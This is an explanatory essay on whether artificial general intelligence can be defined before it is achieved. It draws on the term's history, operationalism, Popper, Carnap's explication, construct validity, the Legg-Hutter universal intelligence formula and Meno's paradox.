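# Can AGI be defined before it is achieved?

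## What is the dispute about defining AGI first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's. OpenAI describes it as its goal, and by 2026 some people were saying it had arrived. Researchers still do not agree on what the term covers. Some hold a definition-first view, that AGI needs a precise definition before anyone can properly pursue or recognise it. Others hold an attempt-first view, that attempts to build AGI can come before a precise definition and help produce one. The two sides often talk past each other, partly because they use "definition" to mean several different things.

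### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms control. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off a new arms race. He defined the AI he had in mind as systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can stand in for a human intelligence in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more general than it was.

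The name spread from a separate coinage. Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* says that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI "in 2002 or so" under the provisional title "Real AI". He thought that title was too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* dates this to 2001.) Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. He never thought the name was ideal, because in his view no real intelligence is totally general and, outside abstract mathematics, nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

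Researchers adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" largely out of frustration. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some of them were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. They felt that their field had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considered the term pejorative because it implied that researchers with narrower aims were wasting their time.

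The term AGI began as a contrast with narrow systems, which leaves much of its meaning open. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and explicitly sets economic value aside. A machine could meet either definition without meeting the other. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what observers measure and which problems a company can put off.

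Much of the trouble comes from the word "intelligence". In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions: 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist L. M. Terman defined it as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as the ability to solve hard problems, and the psychologist E. Boring as whatever intelligence tests measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey of this kind as evidence that the field has no shared meaning for its central term. Legg and Hutter drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They accepted that no standard definition existed and that it is hard to call any single one objectively correct, but they found that many of the definitions meant the same thing in different words.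 They summarized the list in one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

The collection is about intelligence, and only one of its entries mentions AGI, so the number seventy is a poor guide to how much people disagree about AGI. The one-sentence summary does not settle that disagreement either, because it leaves open how wide the range of environments has to be, and how well a machine has to do in them, before its intelligence counts as general.

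### What a definition might supply

A person who asks for a definition of AGI may want a description of the goal, a progress measure, or a success test. A description identifies what sort of thing people are trying to achieve. A progress measure is a quantity that shows whether one attempt came closer to the goal than another, without specifying where the goal lies. A success test is a procedure for deciding whether a proposed result meets the goal. None of these is a route, which is a method known in advance to reach the goal.

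Suppose a physician wants to cure a disease that causes recurrent fevers. She can state her goal, "Patients should get well and stay well," before she knows anything about the cause. If she counts days of fever per month, she has a progress measure. A drug that cuts the count from ten to four beats one that cuts it to eight, but she can't tell from the count whether four is good enough, or whether one winter without fever is a cure. If a laboratory then finds the parasite responsible, a blood test a year after treatment can serve as a success test, and a technician can run it without knowing what the disease is like. But if two drugs both leave parasites in the blood, the test does not show which came closer to a cure. Even with the goal, the measure and the test, the physician still has no drug that works. A village might have a route to the goal and nothing else, if its people drink a bitter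 tea because they like it, never catch the fevers, and have no word for them.

Writers on AI often fail to distinguish between tests, formal definitions, goals and measures of progress. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a second survey by the two researchers who collected the seventy definitions, reports that some authors offer their proposal as a test, some as a formal definition and some as both. It treats the proposals as points on a spectrum and does not try to sort them. OpenAI's phrase about economically valuable work describes a goal but no way to check whether a machine has reached it. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of levels that runs from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" AGI. The scale looks like a measure of progress, but Scientific American notes that the proposal does not specify which tasks to use, or how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one.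 Whether AGI "has a definition" depends a good deal on which of these a person is asking for.

### The case for defining first

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, observed that AI's successes up to then were nearly all narrow. He suggested that this was because researchers had managed to define their goal precisely enough, and to measure progress in a usable way, only in narrow settings. He said that to get further, the field would need "precise, quantitative definitions and measures of intelligence", which would give researchers a target and help them spot good ideas that do not produce results at once. He argued that dictionary definitions cannot do this, although they help people to talk about the same thing. He also rejected the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, because it relies on human judges who have no clear definition of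 intelligence themselves.

The historical part of this argument is fairly weak. Chollet himself qualifies it with "perhaps", and narrow tasks may have been solved first simply because they were easier. A stronger argument of his is that researchers who decline to define intelligence are still guided by an idea of it that no one has examined. He blames such hidden definitions for the field's long fascination with beating people at board games and video games. People need general intelligence to become good at chess, so skill at chess seems like a sign of intelligence, but a program can become good at it without general intelligence.

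More recent papers focus less on how to pursue AGI and more on how to recognise it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* discusses a research team's 2023 claim to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics and defenders largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, and more results of the same kind would not have settled that. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that a definition nobody can measure is "not really much of a definition at all". Although Chollet also wants a measurable definition, the paper calls his inconsistent because he seeks to measure general intelligence while conceding that human cognition is general only in a limited sense.

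A stronger objection, that human-level intelligence is an incoherent target, rests on a flawed analogy with set theory. Bertrand Russell showed in 1901 that describing a collection does not guarantee that it exists. The set of all sets that do not contain themselves, for example, would have to both contain itself and not contain itself. On this argument, human intelligence is a similar collection, because people can reflect on their own thinking, turn the reflection into a new ability, and then reflect on that. No list of human abilities is ever complete, so "human-level intelligence" refers to nothing, and researchers should talk about well-defined sets of tasks instead. But the argument does not derive a contradiction, as Russell did. It shows at most that the list of human abilities has no end, and an endless list can still be well defined, as the list of prime numbers is.

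*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects more carefully that "human-level" has no fixed point of comparison. People differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to count or how to combine the results. This seems right, and it seriously weakens any test of success that specifies only "human-level" performance. *A Definition of AGI* partly answers the objection by using a well-educated adult as the comparison. But some cases are clear even without a fixed comparison. On any sensible choice of people and tasks, a pocket calculator falls short of human-level intelligence, and a machine that outdid every living person at everything would reach it.

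### The case for attempting first

The attempt-first view relies on clear cases like these. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at MIT, Sohl-Dickstein (2025) called the definition of AGI an interesting and nuanced question, but "almost an irrelevant question". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein works at the AI company Anthropic and co-invented diffusion models, a technique behind many image generators. He asked his audience to imagine people who set out to build a machine that can fly. Their machine glides for 100 metres and crashes, and the next year it glides for 180. Later it stays up for almost a minute, then for five minutes without steering, and finally for nearly an hour under control. He said that one could argue at length about when it became a flying machine, but that today the question is silly. He expects arguments about AGI to seem silly eventually too.

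Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, retells the comparison using the Wright brothers. People could quibble over whether the Wrights' machines "really" flew, since birds did it so much better. He writes that the brothers never needed a precise definition of flying, and that one probably would not have helped them. He adds in a footnote that Sohl-Dickstein was arguing only that people who dislike the current definitions of general intelligence should not let that stop them from seeing progress.

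The comparison is persuasive in that limited sense, but it depends on flight having had measures of progress from the start that hardly anyone would dispute, namely distance and time in the air. Sohl-Dickstein also relies on measures. Much of his talk consists of graphs, including graphs of test scores and of the length of the software tasks that models can complete. When a listener doubted whether such tests capture what people care about, he replied that anyone who insists something is missing but cannot quantify it bears a high burden of proof. Chollet could accept much of that, but it remains in dispute whether intelligence has a measure as widely accepted as those for flight. Vastola has doubts about a single scale, and borrows the physicist Max Tegmark's example that nobody would believe in an "athletic quotient" that predicted the winner of every Olympic event.

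Sohl-Dickstein also allows that there is "nuance at the cusp". This concession matters because the cusp is when people would want an answer. Knowing that the question will look silly later doesn't much help someone who has to decide this year whether a machine is AGI.

Luke Muehlhauser made a similar case in *What is Intelligence?*, written in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. He was responding to experts such as Alan Bundy, who had replied to a question about human-level machine intelligence that the concept was not well formed. Muehlhauser's example was the self-driving car. It was unclear whether the term covered a car that followed a buried cable, the 1995 car that crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2% of the trip, or Google's car, which had logged more than 500,000 miles and still struggled with snow. Nobody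 had a precise definition, but this did not seem to have held the engineers back very much. He saw no reason to wait for a precise definition of AGI before discussing it seriously, though he added that the term "is useless if it carries no information".

The same history can also support the other side. Muehlhauser's doubtful cases include the robotic cars that finished a 132-mile off-road course in 2005, in the Grand Challenge organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Chollet cites the Grand Challenge too, as one of the benchmarks (fixed tasks with a scoring rule) whose success shows the importance of clear goals. Both are right, because engineers worked towards the vague goal of a self-driving car through precise intermediate goals, such as finishing the race. It is harder to tell whether intermediate goals lead towards AGI. Muehlhauser admits in a footnote that AI researchers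 have many precise measures but still find it difficult to know how much each bit of progress contributes to AGI.

People on this side can still work on definitions. Vastola finds the flight argument reasonable but spends the rest of his essay on a definition, because the effort clarifies what people are looking for and what they care about. He says the result does not have to be perfectly precise, "just useful". His definition is the ability to accomplish complex goals under constraints, such as limits on time, energy and information, and he sets no threshold above which something counts as intelligent. This is a working definition, a provisional statement that guides work and stays open to revision, and it does not include a test for success.

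### Three separate questions

The dispute can be split into three questions: whether anyone can pursue AGI before defining it precisely, whether they can measure progress towards it, and whether they can certify that it has arrived.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The physician could start looking for a cure with only a rough description of what she wanted, and she could use her count of fever days to measure progress but not to determine when she was done. Certification requires a test that people with different ideas of AGI would accept, and the quarrel over "sparks" suggests that agreeing about what a machine does is not enough to produce one. A good success test, in turn, might do little to help researchers pursue AGI. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature under any definition, because of the state of the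 intermediate capabilities that any plausible AGI would depend on. If that is correct, researchers could agree on a definition and still have no route to AGI.

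## Is a concept meaningless until it has an operational definition?

An operational definition specifies a procedure whose result decides whether a term applies. In its most extreme form, the definition-first view is that a term means nothing until it has an operational definition, so claims about AGI are meaningless without a test for it. Philosophers call this doctrine operationalism, and it began with a physicist's worries about measurement.

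### Bridgman's rule

Percy Bridgman studied matter under extreme pressure at Harvard. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts, he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to keep inventing new ways to measure them. Einstein's theory of relativity troubled him too. Physicists had assumed that all observers would agree on whether two distant events happen at the same time, but Einstein showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman regretted that physics had needed a revolution to find this out, and wanted concepts that would make another one unnecessary.

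Bridgman's (1927) remedy was a rule about meaning, which he stated in *The Logic of Modern Physics*: "We mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations." Newton had defined absolute time by its properties, as flowing evenly regardless of anything else. Bridgman pointed out that every way of measuring time is relative, so nobody can find the absolute time of an event. He concluded that the phrase "absolute time" is meaningless, which is a stronger claim than that absolute time does not exist.

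Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house, a surveyor lays a rod along the wall, marks where it ends, moves it up to the mark and repeats this, counting the rod lengths. For a large piece of land, she measures only one base line this way. She then sights distant points from both ends of the line and calculates the other distances from the angles. This second method assumes that light travels in straight lines and that the triangles it forms obey Euclid's geometry. Bridgman called the first concept "tactual" length and the second "optical" length. Because the operations differ, his rule makes them two concepts, and strictly speaking they need two names. He thought using one name was acceptable in practice because nobody had detected a difference between the results where both methods work. Distances to the stars can't be checked this way because they can't be measured with a rod.

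Psychologists adopted Bridgman's rule enthusiastically. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, treated hunger as the time since an animal's last feeding. Edwin Boring, who seems to have coined the word "operationism", defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Alan Turing later took a related approach in AI when he replaced the question "can machines think?" with a test. If Bridgman was right, AGI researchers need an operational definition of AGI before they can ask whether any machine is AGI.

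### What goes wrong when the test is the meaning

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that the rule would produce endless concepts. Bridgman had admitted that a full account of measuring with a rod would have to include the rod's temperature and even its path and acceleration between positions. If each change of procedure creates a new concept, there are countless kinds of length, and physicists lose the simple, connected theories they wanted. In AI, every benchmark would define its own kind of intelligence, and so would every change in how researchers run it. Two laboratories that reported opposite verdicts from different tests would not be disagreeing, because their verdicts would be about different concepts.

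The rule also makes it hard to say that two methods measure the same thing. Bridgman did not see this as a flaw. He held that scientists must show that two operations measure the same property, at a minimum by getting matching numbers wherever both operations work. That caution is sensible, but his rule gives no reason to expect the numbers to match. Suppose the surveyor gets 300 metres for a field with her tape and 340 metres by sighting. She will look for a mistake. But if "length" meant only the procedure, she would have measured two different things, and the different numbers would not suggest a mistake.

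Donald Gillies, another philosopher, raised the related objection that if a method of measurement defines a concept, nobody can ask whether the method is valid. If "cured" means "passes the blood test a year later", then a patient who passes and falls ill again the next week was cured, and the physician cannot call the test a bad one unless she means something more by "cured". This objection matters a great deal for AI, because critics often complain that a program passed a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Chollet makes this complaint about chess programs, and he could not do so if intelligence were simply whatever the chosen test measures.

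Bridgman gave up much of the doctrine. In 1938 he conceded that his sentence about concepts and operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and he tied the meaning of a term to the conditions under which he would use it. He had always accepted some concepts that nobody can measure directly, such as the stress inside a solid body, as long as the theory around them connected to measurement somewhere. He also counted calculations on paper as operations. Henry Margenau, a physicist at Yale, replied that this made operationalism trivial, while a doctrine that accepted only laboratory procedures would be too restrictive. At a symposium in 1953 Bridgman said that he had created a Frankenstein, and that he had never really analysed what makes an operation suitable. By 1959 he found it incomprehensible that he had once hoped to cover the subject completely.

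So a concept can have meaning before it has an operational definition, but operational definitions are still useful if nobody treats them as the whole meaning of a term. Uljana Feest, a philosopher who has studied their use in psychology, argues that researchers were "partially and temporarily" specifying how they used a word. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier's definition of an element works this way. He counted a substance as an element if nobody had yet broken it down further, so chemists could test the list of elements by trying to break them down and revise it when they succeeded.

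Bridgman's warning about stretching a concept also still holds. He worried most about scientists who use a familiar word in a new domain without noticing that their old ways of applying it no longer work there. People formed the concept of intelligence by dealing with other people and with animals, so tests that suited those cases may not pick out the same thing in a machine.

### Popper's case against starting from definitions

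Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Einstein. In a chapter of his book on the open society, abridged in *Open Society condensed Chapter 11 Essentialism* (2006), he argued that physicists had believed a false theory, and that the word "simultaneous" had not been vague or empty. They had made an assumption that would have been unchallengeable if signals could travel infinitely fast, and Einstein dropped it to remove a difficulty in physics. Popper doubted that analysing the word apart from that difficulty would have achieved much, whereas Bridgman believed that a shrewd enough analysis would at least have prepared physicists for what Einstein found. Popper's view seems more plausible because it explains why the word caused so little trouble for so long. Physicists had no reason to suspect it until they met a problem that depended on its meaning.

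Popper's general argument starts from what a definition can do. *Real and nominal definition* explains that people can read a sentence such as "A puppy is a young dog" in either direction. Read from left to right, it claims to describe what a puppy really is. Read from right to left, it introduces a short label for "young dog". Popper traced the first reading to Aristotle, who thought that knowledge consists of correct descriptions of essences, which people grasp by a kind of intellectual intuition. Popper accepted that people have such intuitions, but not that an intuition can show that anything is true. The second reading is harmless, but it gives no new information about dogs.

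Trying to define every term for the sake of clarity leads to an infinite regress, as Popper pointed out in *Unended Quest*, because each definition contains words that need definitions too. Definitions can reduce the meaning of one word to the meanings of others, but they cannot establish meaning on their own. For example, OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "economically valuable work", so a reader who does not know what AGI covers now has to ask what makes work valuable, and to whom.

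Popper thought that scientists can work with vague words because they avoid making anything depend on them. Nobody can say how many inches high a heap of sand must be to count as a sand dune, or how fast air must move to count as wind. Geologists still use both words without difficulty, and when they need more precision they write "dunes between 4 and 30 feet high". Popper concluded that one should never be more precise than the problem demands. Extra precision tends to waste effort on preliminary work that is then bypassed when the subject really advances.

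This is a good argument about pursuing AGI, but it is much less useful to anyone who has to certify it. Popper allowed that some problems demand more precision, for instance when two theories make such similar predictions that only a finer measurement can separate them. Deciding whether a particular machine is AGI is a problem of that sort. The geologist can also be precise whenever she needs to, because she already has feet and miles per hour. AI researchers who want to replace "very intelligent" with "intelligence between 4 and 30" have no such unit, and Chollet wanted to provide one.

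### Carnap's four requirements

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a procedure, which he called explication, for making a concept more precise when a purpose calls for it. De Benedetto (2023) quotes him as describing it as transforming "an inexact, prescientific concept" into a new exact one. The first step is to give informal explanations and examples that show which use of the everyday word is meant. The next is to propose an exact replacement. Carnap held that because the everyday concept is inexact, it makes no sense to ask whether the replacement is correct, only whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than another.

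He judged replacements by four requirements, which his example of fish illustrates. In everyday use, "fish" once covered whales and seals along with most other sea creatures. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes mammals.

- **Similarity.** The new concept has to fit most of the cases where people used the old one. The narrower concept still covers cod and herring, and Carnap allowed considerable differences, so losing the whales is acceptable.
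- **Exactness.** The rules for using the new concept have to be exact enough to connect it to other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept has to help scientists to state many general laws. Zoologists gave up some similarity for this, because they could say more that was true of all fish once the whales were gone.
- **Simplicity.** Carnap ranked this last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that simplicity decides only between candidates that satisfy the other requirements.

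Carnap developed the method because scholars were quarrelling about the definition of probability. He found that some were trying to define the degree to which evidence confirms a claim, and others how often something happens in the long run. Both concepts were legitimate, and he thought no broader concept covered them. The quarrel over AGI may be partly of this kind. OpenAI's charter and *A Definition of AGI* describe different machines, so people who treat them as rival answers to one question can argue without learning anything about either.

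Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applied Carnap's requirements to intelligence, looking for a definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and AI systems. He examined six candidates: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, getting the most reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting. The requirements rule out defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is easy to measure but has almost no similarity to what people mean by the word. A dictionary entry that mentions the ability to "understand" fails on exactness, since nobody has defined understanding precisely either. Chen also asks whether a word keeps its meaning when applied to machines instead of people, given that engineers can add memory to a computer but not to a person.

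The ability to predict fares best of the six, but Chen objects that it does not explain how predictions lead to behaviour or to any benefit. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions, and calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis.

Chen seems too hopeful in believing that the long debate about how intelligent AI systems are "can finally come to an end". Carnap did not say how much each requirement should count, so a reader who cares more about similarity than Chen does could rank the six differently. Chen also concedes that we can only judge whether a definition is fruitful later, by how many theories come to connect with it. In the meantime he uses substitutes such as testability. If he is right, nobody can know that a definition of intelligence is a good one until researchers have worked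 with it for a while, which is hard to reconcile with the definition-first view.

### How a vague concept gains content from tests

Psychologists faced this problem in practice because they were already selling tests of traits that nobody could define. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out what it takes to show that such a test works. They called an attribute that people are supposed to have, and that shows up in their test performance, a "construct". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, and it becomes an issue when there is no fully adequate standard to check the test against. Cronbach and Meehl did not accept that an operation could supply the whole meaning of a construct. For example, a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need in the body's tissues will not equate it with hours since feeding,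 because two animals that last ate at the same time may have used up different amounts of energy.

Their worked example is an imaginary test, X. Suppose scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) So far, this only relates test scores to sweating. Now suppose the test's designer claims X measures proneness to anxiety. A critic could reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

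More evidence can decide between them. Scores on X correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. People diagnosed with an anxiety state have the highest average score, followed by people with depression, people with no diagnosis, and people with psychopathic personalities. The scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, but they should be related if X measured academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl would then be fairly confident that X measures anxiety, if the current theory of anxiety can explain the links that were found and does not predict any that were not.

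Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that connects constructs to one another and to observations a "nomological network". In their view, researchers clarify what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs, at least some of which must involve things people can observe. A new construct has few links and a loose meaning, and it becomes clearer as researchers add more links. They acknowledged that psychologists did not yet know precisely what anxiety was, because they were still discovering the laws about it.

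The network view avoids the main objections to Bridgman's rule. Rods and light beams can both measure length if a well-supported theory connects them to the same quantity, even at distances where nobody can compare them directly. A test can also be wrong, because its results may not fit the concept's other links in the network.

In another of their examples, an investigator starts with a rough idea of intelligence and tries seven tests. Scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and spotting similarities correlate with one another. Reaction time, finding the middle of a line and telling one touch on the skin from two don't fit this pattern. He decides that intelligence is skill with words, and finds some support for this because people with low scores also misread complicated directions. But performance on a puzzle with coloured blocks, which the examiner explains entirely in mime,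 turns out to be closely related to whatever the first four tests have in common, so he has to revise the concept again. He could not have written the final definition at the start, but without his rough idea he would not have known which tests to try.

Sometimes people even come to trust a test more than the standard that first justified it. Psychologists valued Binet's early intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl would have trusted a child's IQ score of 135 over three teachers who complained that the child was stupid, and would have looked for what was distorting the teachers' view. They compared this to how thermometers replaced the sense of touch for judging temperature.

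This account is limited because, as Cronbach and Meehl wrote, nobody can validate a test publicly unless its users accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for physical attacks and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test works and the first that it doesn't. The argument over "sparks" of AGI was much like this. The method is also demanding. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

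Machines raise a further problem, because the known links between abilities come from studying people. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes AI systems that can solve research-level mathematics problems yet assert that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A person who could solve such problems would almost certainly not make that mistake. Bridgman's warning about stretched concepts therefore applies to human tests given to machines. A high score may mean much less for a machine than for a person, and researchers would have to establish the links between abilities again for machines before they could interpret it in the usual way.

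### Defining too early

Some scientists think an early definition can do harm. The philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba argued in 2002 that people who try to define "life" today are like people who tried to define "water" before there was a molecular theory. At best, those people could list familiar properties, such as being clear, liquid and good at dissolving things. Such a list would not have shown alchemists that nitric acid, which they called *aqua fortis*, or "strong water", wasn't water. Chemists could say that water is H₂O only once they had a theory of molecules. Definitions of life face similar counterexamples. Fire grows and consumes fuel but isn't alive, and a mule is alive but normally can't reproduce. Cleland and Chyba expected the arguments to go on until biologists had a theory of what living things have in common.

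Francis Crick and Christof Koch took the same position when they proposed in 1990 that neuroscientists should start studying consciousness. They thought everyone had a rough idea of what the word meant, and that a precise definition should wait until people understood the problem better.

The comparison with water fits intelligence better than it fits AGI. Water had a hidden structure for chemists to discover. Intelligence may have one too, in which case a definition written today could easily be based on the wrong features. But AGI is partly a standard that people set. Even with a better theory of intelligence, people would still have to decide how much work counts as "most economically valuable work" and which human should serve as the comparison.

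A more practical reply is that scientists need some definition in order to choose what to study. Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, made this case in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020), a response to Pei Wang. Wang had defined intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", meaning roughly that an intelligent system copes with new situations although it is short of information and time. Thórisson agreed with Wang that premature definitions can lead researchers astray, and asked how anyone could properly define what they don't understand. Yet nobody can study a phenomenon without making some assumptions about it. He answered that a working definition should act as a searchlight that draws attention to key aspects of the subject, and that researchers should improve it as soon as they can.

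Thórisson also showed how a poor working definition misleads. If psychologists defined a child's cognitive development as the difference in the child's abilities between two dates, they would compare scores from those dates and neglect the process of growth they had set out to understand. He thought people often cause this problem by making definitions too short, and he preferred long working definitions for complicated subjects.

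Thórisson then found a gap in Wang's definition. Sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket, and species adapt through evolution, but Wang had neither in mind. Thórisson proposed adding that the adaptation has to be "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the agent, or someone else, can impose arbitrary conditions on it, such as doing the dishes before noon without breaking any.

The exchange shows how a working definition can guide research, but also how much the choice of definition can decide in advance. As Thórisson reads Wang's account, ordinary software isn't intelligent, however useful it is, because it cannot create new programs. A researcher who accepts this will look for machines that can, while one who defines intelligence by performance may see no reason to. Neither can refute the other by citing a definition, but they can compare how far their research gets.

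The history of AI offers some evidence of how much the lack of a definition hinders research. Nguyen notes that the workshop proposal in which John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" contained no attempt to define intelligence. Researchers worked instead on particular abilities, such as reasoning and language. Those in each research programme largely judged their own progress, and people kept changing what counted as intelligence as machines mastered tasks that had once seemed hard. Nguyen considers a clear notion of intelligence essential to the field's coherence, but he also describes the field's capabilities as extraordinary despite its weak conceptual foundations. The most likely way to reconcile these claims is that unclear concepts have hindered the evaluation of AI systems more than their development. Nguyen doesn't define intelligence himself, but he lists features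 that most people associate with it, such as learning, planning and efficiency, and says that each comes in degrees.

### An exact definition that nobody can apply

A definition can be perfectly exact and still be useless as a test. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter turned their one-sentence summary, about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

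The agent, π, is the person or machine whose intelligence is in question, and Υ(π) is its score. An environment, μ, is anything, such as a game, that responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent earns in μ on average. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. Σ means that all the results are added together.

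The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight. An environment with a 1-bit program gets a weight of 1/2, one with a 3-bit program gets 1/8, and every extra bit halves the weight. Simple environments count the most, but an agent needs to do well in a great many of them to score near the top.

Nobody can calculate this score, partly because there are infinitely many environments, but more fundamentally because no program can compute K in general. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a short program that goes through the environments one by one until it finds one whose K is over a million bits, and then generates it. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the environment's K being over a million. Someone who finds a 500-bit program for an environment knows that K is at most 500, but usually can't show that no shorter program would work. Some of the shorter programs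 keep running without producing anything, and no general method can tell which of them never will.

The score also depends on the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, whose shortest programs on one machine are 1 bit and 3 bits long. Agent A does very well in the first environment and badly in the second, while Agent B is mediocre in the first and excels in the second. On another machine, designed to give the second environment the shorter program, the weights could be reversed, which would help Agent B.

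| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3625 | 0.5125 |

A's first score, for example, is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.4625. A is more intelligent than B with the first machine and less intelligent with the second, although neither agent has changed.

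A theorem limits this effect. For any two general-purpose reference machines, their values of K can differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. This is reassuring when K runs into the millions and the fixed number is small, but it does not help here, because a two-bit change was enough to reverse the ranking. Researchers could agree on a standard machine, much as they once agreed on a standard metre, but anyone whose favoured agent lost by that choice could reasonably ask why that machine was chosen.

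The formula does very well on Carnap's requirement of exactness. It may also meet his requirement of fruitfulness, since people can prove theorems about it, and Nguyen regards formal accounts of this sort as idealisations worth studying. It would be meaningless under Bridgman's original rule, because nobody can carry out the operation. Like the one-sentence summary, it sets no threshold for AGI. To get an actual number, one has to choose a finite list of environments, a reference machine and a substitute for K, and those choices can decide which agent scores higher, as A and B show.

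## How can anyone search for what they cannot yet define or find?

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, from the fourth century BC, a young aristocrat asks Socrates almost exactly this question. Meno first asks whether virtue can be taught. Socrates replies that he cannot know what virtue is like until he knows what it is, and he finds fault with each of the several definitions Meno offers. Meno then asks how Socrates can look for a thing when he has no idea what it is, and how he would know it if he met it.

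Meno's challenge is that a person who knows nothing about what she is searching for has no reason to look in one place rather than another, and may not recognize it if she finds it. Researchers who pursue AGI without a precise definition seem to face both problems.

### Testing an answer before finding it

Plato's solution was that souls know everything before birth, so what people call learning is remembering. To support this, Socrates questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of 2 feet, which has an area of 4 square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy suggests 4 feet, but that gives 16 square feet. He tries 3 feet and gets 9. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy works out that a square built on the diagonal has an area of exactly 8.

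Whether or not the boy had past lives, he could test any answer from the start by counting square feet, so he could see that lengths of 4 and 3 feet were wrong before he knew which length was right.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that hardly anyone had accepted Plato's solution and that nobody had offered another. In a passage from *The Tacit Dimension* that *more Meno* reproduces, he wrote that people who know what they are looking for have no problem to solve, and people who don't know can't expect to find it. Since scientists do solve problems, Polanyi concluded that they must know more than they can put into words. A scientist who sees a good problem has an "intimation" of how some unexplained facts fit together, which guides her towards an answer she cannot yet describe.

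*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives many examples of tacit knowledge. People can ride a bicycle without knowing how they keep their balance. They recognise a friend at a glance, although any description they gave would fit millions of others. British police helped witnesses to assemble a suspect's likeness from a file of 550 facial characteristics, and even then the picture was only one clue among several. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him pictures of a suspected accomplice named Gold, and recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking.

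People might likewise recognise AGI without being able to define it. But Fuchs could recognise Gold because he had met him, and doctors, another of Polanyi's examples, learn to recognise diseases by examining patients under a teacher who can correct them. Nobody has had that sort of practice with AGI, and the people who claim to recognise it disagree with one another.

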